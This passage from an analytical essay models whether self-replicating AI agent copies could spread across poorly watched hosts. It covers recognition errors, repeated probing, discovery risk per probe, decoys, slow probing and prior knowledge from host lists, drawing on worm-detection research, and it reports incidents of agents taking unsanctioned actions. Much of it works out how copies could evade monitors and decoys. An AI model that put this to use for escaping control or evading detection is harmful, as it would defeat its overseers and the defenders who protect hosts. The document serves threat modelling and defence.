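| AUC | Highest R when 5% of hosts are permissive | Smallest permissive share that sustains spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 7.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 5.4% |
| 0.99 | 1.25 | 3.5% |
| Perfect | 1.50 | 2.5% |

The AUC has to be about 0.96 for R to reach 1. An improvement from 0.95 to 0.97 would look minor on a benchmark, but it could be enough to make a shrinking population grow. An evaluator would struggle to measure the AUC that precisely, and the 0.96 figure depends on the assumption that the scores are bell-shaped.

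Luck also affects whether a copy spreads. Herley considers an attacker who expects one success in 1,000 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker still has a 37% chance of having had no successes, and one with a limited budget may be bankrupt by then. A copy's lifetime similarly limits how many attempts it can make. In the example with errors, about 61% of the copies on permissive hosts would never place another copy on a permissive host, compared with 40% under perfect recognition.

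### Looking more than once

A copy can mistake fewer strict hosts for permissive ones by probing each host more than once. Suppose it probes a host up to n times, stops at the first sign that the host is strict, and places a new copy only if the host passes every probe. If a strict host passes one probe with probability 0.1 and the errors are independent, it passes two with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

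| Looks to pass | Permissive hosts accepted | Chosen hosts that are permissive | Effort per new copy | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 27 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 64% | 77% | 47 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 51% | 96% | 64 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 41% | 99.5% | 78 | 0.76 |

The second look is well worth taking because it removes nine tenths of the remaining false positives while losing a fifth of the permissive hosts. By the third look, few false positives are left to remove, but the copy still rejects a fifth of the permissive hosts it has found and has to search for replacements. Two looks are therefore best, and they give an R just under 1.

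The best number of looks depends mainly on how much a mistake wastes. In the example, a second look is worthwhile only if a placement uses more resources than about 8 probes, and a third only if it uses more than about 47. If a placement uses fewer resources than about 2 probes, a copy does best to ignore the signs and place everywhere.

Psychologists and biologists have found the same kind of optimum. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues) proves that, for a family of two-choice tasks, some trade-off between speed and accuracy always maximises the rate of reward. *Optimal sampling and signal detection* (Abbott and Sherratt, 2013) models how long an animal should examine each object before accepting or rejecting it. The best length of time depends partly on the ratio of desirable to undesirable objects, and predators should decide quickly when the benefit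 of looking longer would not justify the delay.

Animals seem to get this roughly right. Getty and Krebs's *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey* treats great tits' search for hidden prey as a signal detection problem. When the mix of prey changed, the birds' attack rate shifted in the predicted direction, but with a delay. Their behavior fitted the average conditions over the past several hours better than the current ones.

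Requiring a host to pass every look is a crude rule, because it ignores how strong the earlier evidence was. Wald (1945) developed a better one in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After each observation, the tester calculates how many times more likely the evidence so far would be under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when this ratio crosses either of two fixed limits. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

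In the example, a good sign multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a bad sign multiplies it by 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. Suppose a copy drops a host when the ratio falls below 1, since the host is then a worse prospect than a fresh one, and places a copy when the ratio exceeds 20. Two good signs in a row are enough for it to place a copy, while a good sign followed by a bad one leads to another look. This rule accepts 76% of permissive hosts and 1.2% of strict ones, which gives an R of 1.04. The gain over two looks is small, but it raises R above 1.

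Defenders face a related choice about whether to act on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

### When errors repeat

Repeated looks help much less when their errors are not independent. A server that seems abandoned but reports to a monitoring team will probably seem abandoned again the second time.

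Suppose half of the strict hosts that pass the first look also pass the second, instead of a tenth, while permissive hosts pass at the same rate as before. Two looks then give an R of 0.77, barely higher than with one look. If more than about 56% of those strict hosts pass again, the second look lowers R. If the second look always gives the same result as the first, for both types of host, it uses a probe without adding information, and R falls to 0.72.

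*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed login that an AI agent mistook for a successful one. During an authorised security test on a university network, the agent, ARTEMIS, tried a default password on a system. The login failed, and the system returned ARTEMIS to the login page with the standard web response for success. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in. Repeating the attempt would have produced the same response and, without some other check, the same mistake.

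A second opinion from another AI model may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on standard benchmarks and found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

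These were exam-style questions, so the figures may not carry over to judging hosts. But copies of one agent share the same model, so their errors are likely to be at least as similar as those of different models. Looks that rely on different kinds of evidence would probably repeat fewer errors. An evaluator who measured f on single looks and then multiplied it across looks would tend to overestimate how well copies can select hosts.

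### Which of Herley's assumptions hold for AI copies

Herley offers little evidence that real scammers behave as his model predicts. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he counts how often scam emails mention Nigeria but has no data on which emails succeed. Scammers may have copied an early success. Many may also be Nigerian, with local knowledge and trusted accomplices that would be hard to replace elsewhere. This criticism weakens his explanation of the emails more than his mathematics. As with the foraging rule, the best cut-off gives an upper limit on R whether or not anyone uses it.

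Herley's attacker also doesn't reproduce, which makes a larger difference. In his model C and G are fixed, so rarer targets always call for a stricter cut-off. When permissive hosts are rarer, a copy's R also falls, which makes its effort less valuable and a wasted placement a smaller loss. On the ROC curve with an AUC of 0.93, reducing the permissive share from 5% to 1% should make copies less strict, because the best cut-off then accepts 70% of permissive hosts instead of 58%. If C and G kept their original values, it would accept only 29%.

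Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, found a similar reversal in a model of animal behavior. When predators are more common, the best policy can be to flee less readily from a suspicious noise. An animal that flees loses energy and must forage again later, when predators will be just as common, so it can't flee every time. The standard theory predicts that the animal should flee more readily, because it models each decision separately.

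Herley's table therefore does not reliably predict how many permissive hosts copies would find when R is well below 1. His argument still applies to whether spread can sustain itself, because that test fixes C and G at their values when R = 1.

AI most directly threatens the assumption that each attempt takes work. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) built on Herley's explanation. Like him, they thought the labor of talking victims into paying limited scams, and they predicted that language models would do that labor. A scammer who could run thousands of conversations at once would no longer need to deter doubtful people.

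Some of this has since happened. Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) reports that OpenAI disrupted a Cambodian network, still run by people, that used ChatGPT for romance, investment, gambling and fake police scams at the same time. Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) reports that researchers expect chatbots to take over the long trust-building stage, with a person stepping in only at the end. The cost of an attempt has fallen for other crimes too. In *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), a complete run of an automated extortion prototype cost about $0.70 in commercial model usage, which could make small victims worth attacking.

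Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, go further and treat false positives as almost harmless. They argue that if 1% or 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a weakness that didn't exist, the attacker loses only 1% or 10% of the value. This is about right for copies if the 10% is a share of attempts. If a tenth of placements in the example went to strict hosts, with t still 0.8, R would be 1.28 instead of 1.33. But if a test reports a false positive *rate* of 10%, that means a tenth of all strict hosts are mistaken for permissive ones. Strict hosts are so much more common that they would then receive 70% of placements.

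Lin and colleagues measured something closer to the share of attempts. They compared AI agents with ten security professionals on a network of about 8,000 machines. One agent, ARTEMIS, checks each finding before reporting it. Of the weaknesses reported by one version of ARTEMIS, which cost $59 an hour, about as much as a professional, 82% were real. For another version, which cost $18 an hour, the figure was 55%. The figures for three other agents were between 57% and 80%, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports.

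If the same shares applied to the hosts that copies chose in the example, and t were still 0.8, R would be 1.23 and 1.03. The comparison is loose because a host can have a real weakness without being permissive, and because the share of correct reports depends on how many weaknesses the network had. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

AI judgement is getting cheaper as well as better. Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million company emails for passwords. The best model found over 600, and more than 95% of its reports were correct. An older tool found about 300, with just under 70% of its reports correct. Searching the whole collection cost roughly $60 to $100 with low-cost models and $1.50 with the older tool, but the price of a given level of ability had fallen a hundredfold since the first GPT-4.

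In the example, if probes cost a tenth as much and errors were independent, three looks would be best. R would then be 2.37, close to the 2.73 for perfect recognition, so imperfect recognition would hardly limit spread. Extra looks help much less if errors repeat. If errors repeat completely, the same reduction in probe cost brings R only to 0.99.

C measures a copy's lifetime effort rather than wages, so cheap AI labor doesn't by itself make C zero. A copy that spends a third of its expected time on a bad placement loses that time, whatever electricity costs. C reaches zero only when placements are so quick, or strict hosts so lenient, that placing a copy on even a strict host is worth the effort. If a placement took 1 unit instead of 20, copies that placed on every host would have an R of 3.4, compared with 2.86 if they chose only permissive hosts, so mistakenly placing a copy on a strict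 host would no longer lower R.

Even a very capable judge would remain uncertain about some hosts, because whether a host is permissive depends partly on what happens after the probe, such as whether someone reads next week's alert or cancels an unused account. Better reasoning about the signs can raise the AUC only up to the limit these events set, and nobody has measured that limit.

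## The risk that a probe is noticed

The owner of a probed machine may notice the contact, trace it to the host it came from and get the copy there shut down. The discovery risk per probe, h, is the chance that one probe leads to the removal of the copy that made it. To isolate the effect of this risk, we again assume that each probe shows for certain whether a host is permissive.

### Adding discovery to the search formula

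In the worked example, a copy spends an average of 1 + k·d = 2 units per probe, including any placement that follows. Since it has 60 units to spend on average, each probe and whatever follows it carry a risk of ordinary removal of about 2/60, or 3.3%. Discovery adds h to that. The number of probes a copy makes in its lifetime is 1 divided by the total risk, and each probe leads to a new copy with probability d, which gives

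R = d/[(1 + k·d)/B_P + h].

Without discovery, a copy makes 30 probes and R is 1.5, as before. If h is 1%, the copy makes about 23 probes and R is 1.15. R falls to 1 when h is 1.7%, or one probe in 60.

Leaving the first term out of the denominator can only make R larger, so

R ≤ d/h.

A copy needs 1/d probes on average to find a permissive host, and can make at most 1/h on average before somebody discovers it. If h is larger than d, copies can't sustain themselves, however cheap probing is and however long their hosts would have let them run. (The bound assumes that copies use only permissive hosts. If strict hosts were worth using, d would have to include them.)

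| Discovery risk per probe | R, probe costs 1 | R, probe costs 0.1 | R, probes free | Bound d/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.73 | 3.00 | none |
| 0.1% | 1.46 | 2.59 | 2.83 | 50 |
| 1% | 1.15 | 1.76 | 1.88 | 5 |
| 2% | 0.94 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.5 |

The bound is loose when search and placement are expensive, but it matters more as they get cheaper, because it does not change when costs fall. If probes were free and never noticed, copies could sustain themselves however rare permissive hosts were. If h is 1%, at least 1.5% of hosts have to be permissive, even with free probes. Cutting the costs of probing and placement to a tenth raises R to 15 if nobody notices the probes, but only to 3.75 if h is 1%.

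The risk of discovery also makes repeated looks less attractive. In the example with recognition errors, where probes were independent and used few resources, three looks at each host were best and gave an R of 2.37. If each look carries a 1% risk of discovery, two looks are best and R is 1.22.

All of this assumes that h stays the same as probes use fewer resources. That seems reasonable if a probe only takes less computing, since it leaves the same record on the other machine. The assumption is less safe for a more capable agent, whose contacts might look more ordinary.

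### The same trade-off in animals

Animals often find the best food where predators are most active. Conventional foraging models assume that an animal maximises its net rate of energy intake, and they commonly fail to predict where animals feed under these conditions. In *Foraging and predator avoidance*, Gotceitas describes an alternative rule, in which the animal minimises its mortality rate divided by its foraging rate. Gilliam and Fraser tested this rule successfully in 1987.

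For copies, following this rule maximises R. R is the number of new copies produced per unit of effort divided by the removal risk per unit of effort, so the policy with the least risk per new copy has the highest R. Suppose a copy in the example, with d at 5% and h at 1%, could instead search a richer but more closely watched network, where d is 10% and h is 5%. It would place new copies a third faster there, but its R would fall from 1.15 to 1.0.

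The rule is not best for every aim. *General Results concerning the Trade-Off between Gaining Energy and Avoiding Predation* shows that, under certain baseline conditions, the rule is optimal for an animal that has to reach a fixed state, such as a given size. An animal that has to survive until a fixed time, and then benefits from whatever it has gained, faces a different problem. Copies that grow as fast as possible might also accept more danger. If h on the richer network were 3.8%, R there would be slightly below the quieter network's 1.14, but the population would grow about 20% faster.

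### How defenders caught scanning worms

The best evidence on how quickly defenders can notice probing comes from the worms of the early 2000s. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applied Wald's sequential test to outside addresses that contacted a network. Each time an address contacted a new local machine, the detector updated a likelihood ratio, which compared how probable the results of its contacts so far would be for a scanner and for an ordinary visitor.

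The detector judged each address by whether its contacts succeeded. Jung and colleagues assumed that ordinary visitors reach a working service at least 80% of the time and scanners only 20%. A failed contact therefore multiplied the ratio by 4, and a successful one divided it by 4. The detector flagged an address when the ratio reached 99, which took four failures in a row.

They tested it on 24-hour connection logs from two research laboratories. At the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, it flagged all 122 scanners that the existing system had caught, after an average of 4 contacts instead of 20. It also wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently harmless addresses, nearly all of them web crawlers and proxies.

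In *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004) simplified the method so that network hardware could use it to monitor machines inside an organisation. Their device tracks each machine's failed contacts minus its successful ones and blocks new connections when the count gets too high. They found it could stop a scanning machine after fewer than 10 scans. In a 72-minute record of traffic from a site with 6,000 hosts, only three internal machines would have exceeded a limit of 10, all for harmless reasons. But the record covered the site's internet link, because the researchers couldn't get traffic from inside an organisation, where the device was meant to work.

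They also described a threshold much like the bound d/h. A worm grows if an infected machine finds, on average, more than one victim before the device stops it. In one simulated network, where the device allowed 10 scans and half of all scans left the network, a worm could grow only if more than 20% of addresses were vulnerable. In the worked example, defenders who caught a copy after 10 probes on average (h = 10%) would hold R to 0.38.

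A careful AI agent might be much harder to catch. The detectors worked because random scanning mostly fails. At Berkeley, only about 4.4% of the addresses were in use, so a worm trying addresses at random soon made enough failed connections to be detected. A program that contacts a few working machines and gets ordinary answers produces almost no failed connections.

Even some worms contacted too few machines for Jung and colleagues' detector to classify them. It left 5 of 32 known worm sources undecided at Berkeley and 6 of 51 at the other laboratory, none of which had tried more than six machines. Weaver and colleagues excluded worms that find targets without scanning, for instance by using a list. An agent that reads documents and reasons about where to look may be more like those worms than like ones that scan.

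### What recent tests measured

Newer tests suggest that discovery depends heavily on which monitoring tools a defender has. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let AI agents attack a staging version of its own research platform, with the same defences as the real one. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. Changing only the monitoring product could therefore raise h from zero to a substantial level.

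AI defenders can raise the chance of discovery. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent against practice networks with and without AI defenders. In a military-style scenario, the attacker took all 16 hosts without a defender and none with one. In a business scenario, a defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced compromised hosts by 45%. But the defenders also hardened the machines, so these results reflect both a smaller permissive share and a higher discovery risk.

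Only discoveries that end in removal count towards h, because a defender can notice a probe and still fail to stop the attacker. In their business scenario, a defender running on a small model detected the attacker ten times faster than one running on a leading model. But it failed to change the network's credentials and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 hosts, as many as with no defender.

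The response also has to be quick. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found that defenders would have about 30 seconds between an AI attacker's initial network scan and its first attempt at exploitation, at least in the one set-up it tested. A person reading alerts would usually be too late, but an automatic response could be fast enough. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, connected a decoy login page to an automatic block on Google Cloud. The system was refusing the attacker's requests within 303 milliseconds of the start of its login attempt, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

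None of these studies reports a risk per probe, so there is no good estimate to replace the example's 1%. An evaluator could measure the risk by counting the distinct hosts an agent contacts before a defender removes it, but that takes many contacts. Even 300 unnoticed probes would show with 95% confidence only that h was below about 1%.

### When one discovery exposes every copy

The formula assumes that a discovery removes one copy and doesn't affect the others, which can happen. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, five agents attacked a server together, each with its own identity. The server cut off three of them 39 to 59 seconds after giving them a fake credential, and the other two kept their access.

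A single alert can also lead to every agent being shut down. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. On 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one test system. Within an hour, staff had ended every evaluation run, including those that had done nothing wrong. They could do this because AISI controlled all the machines. Nobody would have that control over copies on hosts with hundreds of different owners, but one captured copy might reveal an account or payment that led to the others.

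A discovery risk too small to reduce R much can still make it nearly certain that at least one probe is noticed. If h is 0.1%, R is 1.46, only slightly below 1.5. But if 100 copies make 50 probes each, the chance that all 5,000 probes go unnoticed is 0.999 to the power 5,000, or 0.7%. AI agents can realistically act on that scale. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved thousands of individual actions, according to *BlueSTAR* (2026).

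Let h_all be the chance that one probe exposes the whole lineage. The copies can then make at most 1/h_all probes between them, on average, before exposure. Since each probe leads to a new copy with probability d, the lineage places at most

d/h_all

new copies on average before defenders can remove it. If every discovery exposed the whole lineage and h_all were 0.1%, the limit would be 50 copies. If only one discovery in ten did so, it would be 500. The ratio has the same form as the bound on R, but it limits the total number of new copies instead of the number that each copy makes.

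The branching model is unreliable here because it treats the copies' fates as independent. When R is 1.5, the chance that 100 separate lines all die out is practically zero under the model, which implies that large populations are safe. But if one discovery can lead defenders to remove all the copies at once, a large population is in more danger than a small one because it makes more probes. R could stay at 1.46 until the day that happened.

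That limit counts only the copies placed before exposure, and more can follow if defenders are slow. At AISI, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, three days before the alert. In the worked example, the number of copies doubles every 83 probe-times. Three days is less than one doubling time if a probe takes an hour, but enough for 52 doublings if it takes a minute, though the copies would run out of permissive hosts long before then.

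Removal also has to be nearly complete. If five copies escaped and conditions stayed the same, the chance that all five lines would die out on their own would be only about 13%. Defenders would have better odds if what they learned from the captured copies helped them find the rest sooner.

Defenders have to notice a lineage before they can remove it. Rohloff and Başar, in *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms*, prove that passively watching local addresses is not enough to detect a worldwide worm that scans random addresses at a constant rate both quickly and with few false alarms, even under idealised conditions. One difficulty is that constant unwanted scanning on the internet hides a worm's early growth. AI copies that probed less than worms would probably be even harder to detect from a single network.

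Sharing alerts helps defenders contain a worm. Weaver and colleagues simulated containment devices that each became slightly more sensitive whenever another device blocked a machine. This hardly changed the threshold above which a worm could spread widely, because a worm below the threshold causes too few alerts to make the devices much more sensitive. Above the threshold, sharing alerts greatly reduced the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm infected. In the terms used here, h rises as the population grows, so R falls. The opposite happens in Crawley and Tanaka's model, where cooperation makes larger populations do better. Sharing alerts also means that a few false alarms can make every device more sensitive, which causes more false alarms.

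### Probing slowly

One objection is that an AI agent has no need to hurry. It could probe so rarely that its contacts disappeared among everyone else's.

Waiting longer between contacts doesn't help a copy if each contact carries the same risk regardless of timing. A failed login goes into the log whether it comes a minute or a month after the last. Sellke and colleagues found that waiting also doesn't help against a limit on a machine's total scans. Waiting does help against alarms that respond to the rate of probing. Weaver and colleagues' device allows about one failed contact a minute, so a worm slower than that can escape it. That limit is far stricter than the older cap of one new address per second.

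Even so, the lower limit greatly slows an outbreak. Weaver and colleagues considered a network of about 65,000 addresses, 256 of them vulnerable, and a worm that aimed half its scans at addresses inside the network. At one scan per second, the number of infected machines would initially double every 8.5 minutes. At one scan per minute, it would double every 8.5 hours, which they judged slow enough for people to notice the outbreak and act.

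Waiting also uses up a copy's time on its host. The owner may reinstall the machine or close the account while the copy sits idle. If a copy waits w units after each probe, and idle time is as risky as working time, the formula becomes

R = d/[(1 + w + k·d)/B_P + h].

In the example, each unit of waiting adds 1/60, or 1.7 percentage points, to the risk of removal per probe. If h starts at 1%, even a wait that eliminated discovery would have to be shorter than 0.6 units to be worthwhile. A copy that waited one unit after every probe would have an R of at most 1.0, even if nobody noticed it.

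The calculation changes on neglected hosts. If copies on permissive hosts lasted 600 units instead of 60, an h of 1% would give an R of 3.75. Waiting three units after each probe would raise R to 5.4 if it reduced h to 0.1%. So the objection matters wherever copies are likely to last a long time. This gives defenders another reason to shorten those lifetimes, since copies that have to hurry are easier to notice.

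### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, is a monitored host made to look permissive. Ordinary users have no reason to touch it, so any contact is suspicious. Suppose that copies can't tell decoys from permissive hosts, and that a decoy gets a copy removed as soon as the copy starts a placement there. If δ is the share of probed hosts that are decoys, each probe carries an extra removal risk of δ, and

R = d/[(1 + k·d)/B_P + h + δ].

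R therefore can't exceed d/δ, the ratio of permissive hosts to decoys. With no other discovery risk, one decoy for every three permissive hosts, or about 17 per 1,000 hosts, brings R in the example down from 1.5 to 1. Defenders would need one decoy for every permissive host to keep R from exceeding 1 however few resources probing takes and however long copies last.

Decoys therefore combine well with removing permissive hosts. If defenders kept the decoys and removed half of the permissive hosts, R would fall to 0.6. Getting better at recognising strict hosts would not protect copies from the decoys, because decoys show the same signs that lead copies to permissive hosts.

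A decoy can lower R by wasting a copy's effort, without removing the copy. Keeping a copy busy for 60 units, its whole average lifetime, lowers R as much as removing it. In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) measured how long decoys could occupy AI hacking agents. They built decoy versions of 16 web applications, some run by language models and others by fixed rules. The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the model-run decoys and 30.7 to the rule-based ones. These requests went to a single application, so they don't convert directly into probes. On average, running an agent cost 3.5 times as much as running the model-run decoy it was attacking.

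### How AI agents have responded to decoys

In a recent test, decoys and rerouting together protected nearly every target. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read an application's source code, plan fake pages and credentials, and list the places an attacker would probably try. A router checked requests for contact with any of these. Once it had identified an attacker, it sent all the attacker's later requests to an isolated duplicate of the application.

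Roh and colleagues tested this defence on 40 web applications with known flaws. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of them without the defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, broke into 20 without it and none with it, although only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid. On 20 new applications, the defence reduced ARTEX's break-ins from 15 to none. The router typically identified ARTEX after 5 or 6 requests, in under half a minute. Many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but on the duplicate. A copy placed there would be of no use to the lineage if the isolation held.

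Decoy pages and credentials supplied the router's evidence against ARTEX in less than half of the cases. The most common evidence was an attack on one of the places the planner had predicted. Roh and colleagues didn't test whether simply blocking the attacker would have worked as well. The router reacted to attacks on an application, which correspond more to the start of a placement than to a look at a host, so a copy that looked and moved on might have escaped notice.

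Decoys work only if copies try them. In Ghifiardi's first experiment, a small AI model ignored every decoy on a server, found a real key that the server was leaking, and exported the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi then put a fake key where the real one had been. An even smaller model used it in 19 of 20 sessions, and the server cut the model off each time. So the δ in the formula should count only decoys that copies would choose.

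In the same experiment, closing the leak alone prevented all 20 thefts. The fake key added no further protection, but it did allow attempts to be detected. That may be a small gain against a single thief, but against a population of copies, it holds R down because defenders can remove the copies that try to steal.

### Recognised decoys and slow responses

The bound weakens if copies can recognise decoys. Vero and colleagues told their agents that they might be facing a decoy and could leave if they thought so. On average, the agents recognised 24% of the decoys run by language models. They recognised the rule-based ones far more often, and one agent identified two decoys from an existing toolkit 97% and 99% of the time. The agents recognised decoys with an extra task, such as persuading the agent that the application was secure, about twice as often as plain ones.

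Recognition can also improve suddenly. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI agent identified open-source decoys in 19% of cases on its own and in 97% when its instructions included clues.

With one decoy for every three permissive hosts, copies that recognised 24% of the decoys would have an R of 1.09 instead of 1. If they recognised 97%, R would be 1.48, and the decoys would be almost useless. Defenders would then need about seven decoys for every permissive host to bring R back to 1, even counting the probes that copies waste on the decoys.

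Suspicion also limits the spread of copies if it leads them to avoid real hosts. The agent that most often recognised Vero and colleagues' model-run decoys flagged real applications at a similarly high rate. A copy that rejected 24% of decoys and 24% of permissive hosts would have an R of 0.90, so it would do better to ignore its suspicions. Decoys might therefore protect some real hosts, but only while agents can't reliably tell the two apart. The agents in this test ran on models that newer ones have since overtaken.

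A slow response weakens decoys even if copies never recognise them. Suppose a probe takes a minute and defenders take an hour to remove a copy after it touches a decoy. The copy keeps probing and placing new copies during that hour, which raises R in the example from 1 to 1.32. With a 20-minute response, R is 1.14. The bound d/δ no longer applies, because a copy that has touched a decoy can still set up others.

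Defenders may hesitate to make the response both instant and permanent, because harmless AI agents touch decoys too. In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a fake one it found on the server, and the server cut it off. Ghifiardi recommends limited, reversible responses such as a 15-minute suspension. That spares the legitimate agent, but it also hinders a copy much less than removal would. If a decoy only paused copies for 15 minutes, and a probe took a minute, R in the example would be 1.33.

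## Prior knowledge, learning and sharing among copies

So far we have assumed that each copy searches alone and doesn't know where permissive hosts are common. A real agent would probably know more. Its model's training data describe how organisations run their computers, somebody may already have compiled a list of suitable hosts, and copies could share what they find. All of this would reduce the number of probes needed per new copy, which would lower both search costs and the risk of discovery.

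To see how much such help could matter, suppose that only 1% of probed hosts are permissive instead of 5%. The example's other numbers stay the same, and probes are again always accurate. The search formula then gives R = 0.5, so copies that search without help die out.

### What it is worth to know where to look

Chen and Ji (2008), in *An Information-Theoretical View of Network-Aware Malware Attacks*, worked out how much a computer worm gains from knowing which parts of the internet hold the most vulnerable machines. They divide the addresses into G groups of equal size. Group i holds a share p_i of the vulnerable machines and receives a share q_i of the worm's scans. Vulnerable machines are G·p_i times as common in that group as on average, so compared with a random scan, one of the worm's scans is

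G·(p_1·q_1 + p_2·q_2 + ...)

times as likely to hit one. The base-2 logarithm of this multiple is the number of information bits the worm uses, which gives

early infection rate = random-scanning rate × 2^bits.

Each bit doubles the rate. The equation is close to a definition, since it counts knowledge as information only if it helps scans find vulnerable machines more often. But it measures very different kinds of knowledge on one scale. A hint that halves the area to search provides one bit, and a complete list of the machines vulnerable to Code Red would have provided about 13.5. The equation applies only to the early stage, before a worm starts to run out of machines to infect.

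If a worm scans each group in proportion to the number of vulnerable machines in it, the multiple becomes G times the sum of the squared shares. Chen and Ji call this the non-uniformity factor. It is 1 when vulnerable machines are spread evenly and G when they are all in one group.

Chen and Ji calculated the factor for five data sets from the 2000s. Three recorded addresses that sent unwanted traffic, one listed the victims of a worm called Witty, and one listed web servers. With the internet split into 256 blocks, the factor was between about 8 and 12. With 65,536 blocks, it was between 31 and 127, or five to seven bits. They suggest several reasons for the clustering, including that administrators tend to run the same software on many machines and that some networks are better protected than others.

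Both reasons probably apply to permissive hosts too, but nobody seems to have made comparable measurements of those hosts. The old data are also weak evidence of how cloud accounts are distributed today.

Suppose the hosts in the example fall into ten groups of equal size, with 55% of the permissive hosts in one group and 5% in each of the others.

| How copies choose where to probe | Bits used | Probed hosts that are permissive | R |
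|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 1% | 0.50 |
| In proportion to each group's permissive hosts | 1.7 | 3.25% | 1.18 |
| Only in the best group | 2.5 | 5.5% | 1.57 |
| From a complete, correct list | 6.6 | 100% | 2.86 |

About 1.3 bits of information are enough to raise R to 1. Probing in proportion multiplies finds per probe by 3.25 but R by only about 2.4, because each find still needs a placement. Mistaken knowledge lowers R, which would be 0.27 if all copies concentrated on one of the nine poor groups.

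Copies may not need to know which group is best. Some worms just favored addresses near their own. In Chen and Ji's simulations on data from a university campus, a worm that aimed three quarters of its scans at its own block infected machines about 39 times as fast as one that scanned at random. A worm given the full distribution, and scanning in proportion to it, was 52 times as fast. In the example, copies that made three quarters of their probes in their own group and the rest at random would have a long-run R of about 1.37. Lines that happen to reach the best group stay there and grow, while the others mostly die out, so the spread depends heavily on where the first copy starts.

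Clustering makes evenly spread defenses less effective. Chen and Ji calculated that if the non-uniformity factor is 50, defenders would have to protect 98% of hosts perfectly to slow an informed worm to the speed of a random one. A larger address space might not help much either. They estimated that if hosts were similarly clustered in the much larger IPv6 address space, a worm could spread through part of it faster than Code Red spread through IPv4. That estimate extrapolates far beyond their data.

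Defenders can also use this knowledge. If they removed half of the permissive hosts evenly across all ten groups, copies that probed only the best group would still have an R of 1.06. If they removed the same number from the best group alone, all ten groups would be equally poor and R would be 0.27.

### Lists that age and groups that run out

A ready-made list of hosts is the most valuable kind of prior knowledge. Companies that scan the internet keep searchable records of what they find, and researchers and software projects publish inventories for unrelated reasons. These lists usually show that a host exists and what it runs, but rarely how long an uninvited program would last there. They narrow the search, though a copy would still have to find out where it could last.

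Lists also go out of date, because owners shut servers down, update them or start reading their alerts. Suppose a list is entirely correct when compiled, and half of the remaining permissive hosts turn strict each month. Copies that place a new copy on every listed host without checking have an R above 1 only while at least 30% of the entries are right, or for about 1.7 months. Copies that probe each host first need only 2.5%, so the list stays useful to them for 5.3 months. If their probes have the error rates used earlier (t = 0.8, f = 0.1), they need 7.7%, and the list lasts 3.7 months.

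Assuming a constant rate of decay may be too optimistic for defenders, because the hosts that drop off the list first are likely to be the ones somebody looks after, leaving the most neglected. SentinelOne's survey of exposed AI servers found a persistent core of hosts, which fits that pattern. But some of those hosts were no doubt in normal use by attentive owners, so the survey shows only that many entries on such a list would still be reachable most of a year later.

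Defenders can read public lists too, and they can warn the owners or place decoys where a register will list them.

Even perfect group knowledge becomes less useful as copies take the permissive hosts in the best group. If each group in the example has 10,000 hosts, the best one starts with 550 permissive hosts, and copies that probe only there have an initial R of 1.57. R falls to 1 once 300 of those hosts hold a copy or have been secured after holding one. The copies running at that point will take some more hosts before their number declines, but they can't sustain their spread by moving to other groups, where R is 0.27. Concentrating permissive hosts in one group therefore makes spread easier to start but harder to sustain.

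### Learning from rare successes

Copies that start without such knowledge might learn from experience. Herley pointed out, however, that an attacker needs many successes to build a good classifier and has few successes without one.

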